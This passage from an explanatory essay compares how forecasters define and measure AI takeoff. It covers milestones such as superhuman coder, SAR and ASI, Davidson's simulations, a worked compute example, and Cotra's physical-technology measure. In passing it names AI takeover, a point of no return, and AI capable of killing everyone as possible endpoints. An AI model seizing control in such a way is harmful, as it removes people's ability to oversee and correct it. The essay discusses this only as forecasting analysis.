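The rows that start at SC and AC measure different intervals. AC is easier to reach, so it comes earlier, and a forecaster who had changed no other belief would still have published a longer takeoff in December 2025. Moving the start accounts for only part of the change, because AI Futures Project also estimated the old interval with the new model and found that it had become longer too.

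A cleaner way to update a forecast is to keep its milestones and change only the pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the speed in the AI 2027 story. In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65 percent of that speed, it would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, new data had raised the figure to about 75 percent, which would shorten the interval to 16 months. This scaling assumes that the later part of the story slows by the same proportion as the earlier part, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to complicate that.

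The table also mixes different kinds of number. The 2.9 years is the median of thousands of simulated intervals, while the one year from AC to TED-AI is the gap between two median dates. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely: AC in 2027 and TED-AI in 2028, AC in 2029 and TED-AI in 2035, or AC in 2033 and TED-AI in 2034. The median dates are 2029 and 2034, five years apart, but the median interval is one year.

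The forecasts rest on different conditions as well. Kokotajlo and Lifland held training compute fixed in April 2025, whereas Davidson let it grow.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that each OOM of effective compute lets AI do another 20 percent of tasks, and that people alone add half an OOM a year. Once AI does a share x of the tasks, it multiplies that speed by 1/(1 − x). AI's share then grows by 0.1/(1 − x) a year, and adding up the time for each small step gives:

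years from a share x to 100 percent = 5 × (1 − x)²

Measured from the 20 percent milestone, takeoff lasts 3.2 years, compared with eight if AI gave no help. In the same scenario, takeoff lasts 4.5 years if measured from 5 percent and 1.25 years if measured from 50 percent. The choice of end milestone matters much less, because AI is improving so fast by then that stopping at 90 percent shortens takeoff by only 0.05 years, or less than three weeks.

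Now suppose that AI can at most double the speed of progress, perhaps because experiments take time, and that the last tenth of tasks needs 2 OOMs instead of half an OOM.

| Interval | Years with no cap on the speed-up | Years with a cap of 2 and a hard last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 100 percent | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 20 to 100 percent | 3.2 | 5.95 |
| 50 to 100 percent | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| 20 to 90 percent | 3.15 | 3.95 |

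The last tenth now takes two years, a third of the whole interval from 20 percent. Both changes are needed to produce this result. With hard last tasks but no cap, the last tenth would take about ten weeks, and with a cap but ordinary last tasks, it would take six months.

An early starting milestone therefore lengthens takeoff in either case, because it includes years when people were still doing most of the work. A demanding end milestone adds much time only if the last tasks are hard and AI's help has stopped growing. An AI can fail at 5 percent of remote jobs and still qualify as TED-AI. If jobs behaved like the tasks in this example, that allowance would bring the milestone forward by about five days without a cap and by a year with one. Two forecasters could agree about everything up to 95 percent and still publish very different takeoff times to 100 percent.

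The interval that matters for safety may lie well inside the one forecasters report. In his case for a fast takeoff, Davidson argues that AI capable of giving a clear warning of danger probably arrives after the 20 percent mark, and AI capable of killing everyone probably arrives before 100 percent. If the warning becomes possible at 40 percent and the danger at 70, AI in the example takes 1.35 years to get from one to the other without the cap and 1.55 years with it. Together, the cap and the hard last tasks nearly double the reported takeoff, from 3.2 years to 5.95, but the time between warning and danger grows by only ten weeks, all because of the cap.

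Some of the endpoints people discuss are not levels of capability. Mowshowitz lists several, including an effect on the physical world, a visible takeover by AI, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. He expects people to lose that control gradually, so even a perfect record of events might not give a date for the point of no return.

Writers also use "superintelligence" for different endpoints. When Mowshowitz discusses the chance of superintelligence in 2027, he includes AI that can fully automate AI research (SAR). AI Futures Project reserves the term for ASI, which requires far more than automating research. Two people who predict superintelligence by the same year may therefore disagree about most of what happens before it.

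### Several answers from one forecaster

Davidson's model shows the effect of moving the starting milestone. He expects AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, yet the model's median takeoff is longer for research tasks (4.3 years) than for the economy (2.9 years). His personal median is also longer for research, at five years compared with three for the economy.

AI reaches 20 percent of AI research tasks earlier than 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy, while people are still making most of the progress and the pace is slow. Tom Davidson says in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* that by the time AI can do 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy, it may already do 40 or 50 percent of those in AI research.

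Suppose, in the example above, that AI is always 1 OOM further along in research than in the economy, so that it does 40 percent of research tasks when it does 20 percent of all tasks, and that only its share of research affects the speed of progress, with no cap. Research then takes 3.2 years to go from 20 to 100 percent. The economy reaches 20 percent 1.4 years after research does, but reaches 100 percent at practically the same moment because progress is by then almost instantaneous, so its takeoff lasts 1.8 years. The 1.4-year difference between the two takeoffs equals the one between Davidson's medians only by coincidence. If AI did not speed up progress, both intervals would last eight years, since each covers 4 OOMs.

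If this explanation is right, the proportional difference should be largest when progress accelerates most. Davidson's simulations fit this prediction. At the 10th percentile, where takeoff is fastest, the research interval is twice as long as the general one (1.6 years versus 0.8). At the 90th percentile, it is only 17 percent longer (14.6 years versus 12.5). In the run with lower training requirements for AGI, the research median is 3.7 years, more than double the general median of 1.7.

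Someone watching AI laboratories will therefore see a slower takeoff than someone watching the economy, even though the events are the same. The 4.3-year figure does not imply that research slows takeoff.

Davidson's spoken estimate was shorter than his published median. He told 80,000 Hours that one could easily imagine AI going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in one year if it got the equivalent of a brain ten times larger, and said this was kind of the default. He compared the change to the step from chimpanzees to humans. In his written report, he gives a similar takeoff time of half a year to two years when ability is measured on a single scale, but he objects that such a scale ignores how unevenly AI's abilities develop.

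He also described an interval that starts much later. According to 80,000 Hours, he expects AI first to bring a fivefold gain in productivity and then, a little later, to do all the work of people at OpenAI and DeepMind, except physical jobs such as stacking chips in a data centre. By the 1/(1 − x) rule, a fivefold gain means AI does 80 percent of the tasks. In the uncapped example, automating the remaining 20 percent takes ten weeks. But with the speed-up capped at 2, productivity would never rise fivefold, so this interval would never start.

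### From AGI to superintelligence

Bostrom originally measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's best guess for this interval is less than a year. He defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but he doesn't specify by how much.

Davidson's main reason is that software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year through human effort alone. When someone first trains AGI, there should be enough computing power for its copies to increase the labour in software research more than tenfold. The copies would not need sleep, might think much faster than people and would be superhuman in some areas. Davidson expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. He thinks the doublings would then more likely than not keep getting faster until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders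 of magnitude. Computing power may also be growing very quickly by then, because earlier AI will have helped to design chips and run the factories that make them.

He lists several things that could slow this down. Software progress may have become much harder, or may have to wait for expensive experiments and for training runs that last months. If AGI takes less than 10^28 FLOP to train, there may be too few chips to run the copies needed for a large speed-up. Even so, he expects superintelligence within a year.

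This estimate assumes a faster start than his simulation does. For the years before AGI, the simulation uses a more cautious software doubling time of 2.5 years, which a tenfold speed-up would shorten to three months, not one. If superintelligence required ten doublings, or 3 OOMs, at a constant pace, it would take ten months at one month per doubling and two and a half years at three months per doubling. With the slower start, it could still take under a year, but only if the doublings keep getting shorter.

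Adding this estimate to the 2.9 years may slightly understate the time from 20 percent to superintelligence. For the later interval, Davidson counts an AI as AGI only if it can do all tasks without extra time to think. But his simulation lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving AI more thinking time, and he guesses that this reduces the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs. Full automation can therefore come before AGI in the stricter sense, and neither interval includes the time between them. At the speeds he expects by then, AI might close that gap within months.

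### Milestones that coincide or change places

A series of milestones works best if AI reaches them one at a time and in the expected order. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder (SC) would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), in which case the time between the two milestones would be zero.

A step of zero length can result from a late start just as well as from an extremely fast takeoff. Suppose AI first matches the best researchers at everything except coding in January 2028. If it had mastered coding in March 2027, the step from SC to SAR takes ten months. If it masters coding only in January 2028, the step takes no time. In both cases SAR arrives on the same day and people get the same warning from AI's growing skill at research, but in the second case they don't get an earlier milestone to mark the start.

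The AI Futures Model treats the time after AC as the stage when AI's research taste catches up, but some of that may have happened already. In August 2026, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research taste. Lifland and colleagues report that in these tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers can be checked, although none of the forecasters thought AI had reached AC. Checkable tasks may be easier than choosing a research direction, and matching experts is a lower bar than matching a company's best researcher.

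Under the model's definitions, AI can't become an SAR before it becomes an AC, because an SAR must also pass the AC test. If AI's research taste matched the best researcher's first, it would pass both tests at once when its coding caught up. Better taste would already have been speeding up research, but all of that speedup would come before the interval starts. Takeoff measured from AC would therefore look short, and progress in the years before AC would look surprisingly fast.

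An interval can be negative when the milestones' definitions don't fix their order. In Kokotajlo's August medians, TED-AI came one month before SAR, so the interval from SAR to TED-AI was minus one month. Dividing a distance by an average speed could never give a negative result.

### Milestones that move with the company

SC and SAR are defined by comparison with a particular company, so whether an AI qualifies depends on the company's staff and chips as well as on the AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's imaginary company can run 50,000 copies of an SC on 500,000 chips, or ten chips per copy. A rival with as many researchers but a tenth of the chips could run only 5,000 copies of the same AI, so it would not have an SC unless it could run each copy on one chip instead of ten.

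Hiring also changes the result. If the first company doubled its research staff, it would need 100,000 copies and would not have an SC again until it got more chips or a more efficient AI. Takeoff would then start later and the interval would be shorter, even though no AI's abilities had changed.

Definitions that depend on the gap between people are even more sensitive. Suppose a company's best researcher produces work worth 8 units and its median researcher produces work worth 2. The April 2025 definition requires an SIAR to be 16 times as good as the best researcher, producing work worth 128 units. If the company replaces its weaker staff and the median rises to 4, an SIAR has to be only 4 times as good as the best researcher, which lowers the threshold for superintelligence to 32 units.

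AI Futures Project's later definitions remove much of this problem by testing the AI in a present-day company and, for ASI, comparing it with a hypothetical median professional. But SAR and SIAR still depend on the spread of ability within one company, and the "present day" will change if forecasters reset it with each update.

Informal definitions can also change. Lifland and colleagues describe SAR in November 2026 as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The model's test uses the best researcher at the company, and the best in the world may be considerably better. If so, the newer wording puts SAR later and leaves less time between SAR and TED-AI.

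### Counting back from full automation

Davidson acknowledges that the time between two somewhat arbitrary levels of capability gives only a limited view of takeoff. He also describes what the world looks like a given number of years before AI can do every cognitive task. The table gives the median doubling times, in years, for chips and the world economy at each point.

| Years before full automation | Computation per dollar | World output |
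|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An interval of 2.9 years could describe steady progress or two slow years followed by very rapid progress. The table shows that Davidson's model predicts something closer to the second. With the table, Davidson also doesn't have to choose a starting point, since readers can pick the point at which they would call the change dramatic.

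Takeoff can also be measured between two growth rates. Growth reaches 5 percent a year (a doubling in about 14 years) seven or eight years before full automation, and it reaches 30 percent roughly two years before. By this rough reading, takeoff from 5 to 30 percent growth lasts five or six years, about twice as long as the median interval from 20 to 100 percent of tasks.

The growth figures are almost certainly too high, because the model assumes that firms put AI to work without delay. The rows also don't describe a single future, because Davidson calculated each median separately. The simulation with the median growth in output five years before the end may not be the one with the median growth in chips.

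A more basic limitation is that nobody can use the table to tell how far takeoff has progressed, because people learn how many years were left only after full automation arrives. The choice of end point also affects the table as much as it affects an interval. In the worked example, AI does about 37 percent of tasks two years before the end if there is no cap, but 90 percent if there is a cap and the last tenth is hard. The second figure is higher because the last tenth delays the end, so counting back two years reaches a time when AI already does most tasks.

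### Years of progress in one year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) measure how much ordinary progress AI could compress into a short time. If AI makes software progress ten times as fast for a year, it compresses ten years of progress into one.

This measure doesn't need a starting milestone, and it distinguishes a brief burst from a long acceleration. Two takeoffs might each take a year to go from SC to ASI, but one might stop soon after while the other continued for another 20 years' worth of progress. Researchers can also estimate this measure before takeoff is over. METR made this kind of measurement when it found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

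However, the size of a "year of progress" depends on which past rate counts as normal. Ten years of progress means 4 orders of magnitude at the 2.5-fold annual growth in Davidson's interactive model, but nearly 11 at the 12-fold growth of early 2025. Even if forecasters agree on the rate, they can't tell from the number of years alone what AI will be able to do. Ten years of progress might take a weak system to the level of a good assistant, or a human-level system far beyond every human.

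The total also depends on how much room software has to improve. If it doubles once a year at the normal pace, about 13 years of software progress remain for AI to compress if software can improve by 4 OOMs, and about 40 years if it can improve by 12. Davidson and Houlden based their limits on interviews about how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency, which other people then reviewed. In a LessWrong comment, one of the two calls these estimates especially speculative and accepts that the real uncertainty is far wider than the range in the simulations. A wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. The measure avoids arbitrary milestones, but its largest values depend on an unknown limit.

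AI Futures Project also objects to Davidson and Houlden converting improvements in AI into an equivalent number of additional workers. It considers the quality of research taste a much more natural unit. A thousand mediocre researchers may never find the experiment that one excellent researcher would choose, so improvements are hardest to convert into extra workers where AI most surpasses people.

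### The speed of physical technology

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that AGI and superintelligence are both slippery terms, and that it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming what it can achieve. Cotra therefore measures takeoff by how fast fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and spacecraft would advance once AI could do all their intellectual work. The measure is the number of years' worth of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years or so, that these fields would make in each calendar year.

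People fear that a small lead in AI could become a large military lead, and this depends on how fast physical technology advances. If each calendar year brings 400 years of progress at today's pace, a country with a six-month lead in AI might be 200 years ahead in weapons. If each brings four years of progress, the same country might be two years ahead. Someone who expects AI only to keep science moving at its present pace would expect about one year of progress per calendar year. People with these three expectations might all agree on the time from AC to ASI, so measuring only that interval would miss a disagreement that matters far more for policy.

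The measure would give little warning of the fastest takeoffs, though. On Cotra's fast view, physical technology barely changes during the months when AI is improving itself, so someone watching only batteries and spacecraft would see nothing unusual until AI was far beyond human ability. The measure would give more warning on the slow view, because the physical world changes earlier.

Counting years of progress is also easier for some technologies than for others. A battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram can be compared with the trend of the past two decades. There is no such trend for a technology that doesn't exist yet, so saying that nanotechnology would have taken people 200 years is itself a forecast. Cotra's measure still needs a starting milestone, because the count begins when AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields. If AI had doubled the pace of research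 before then, the measure would leave out that part of the acceleration, just as an interval that starts too late does.
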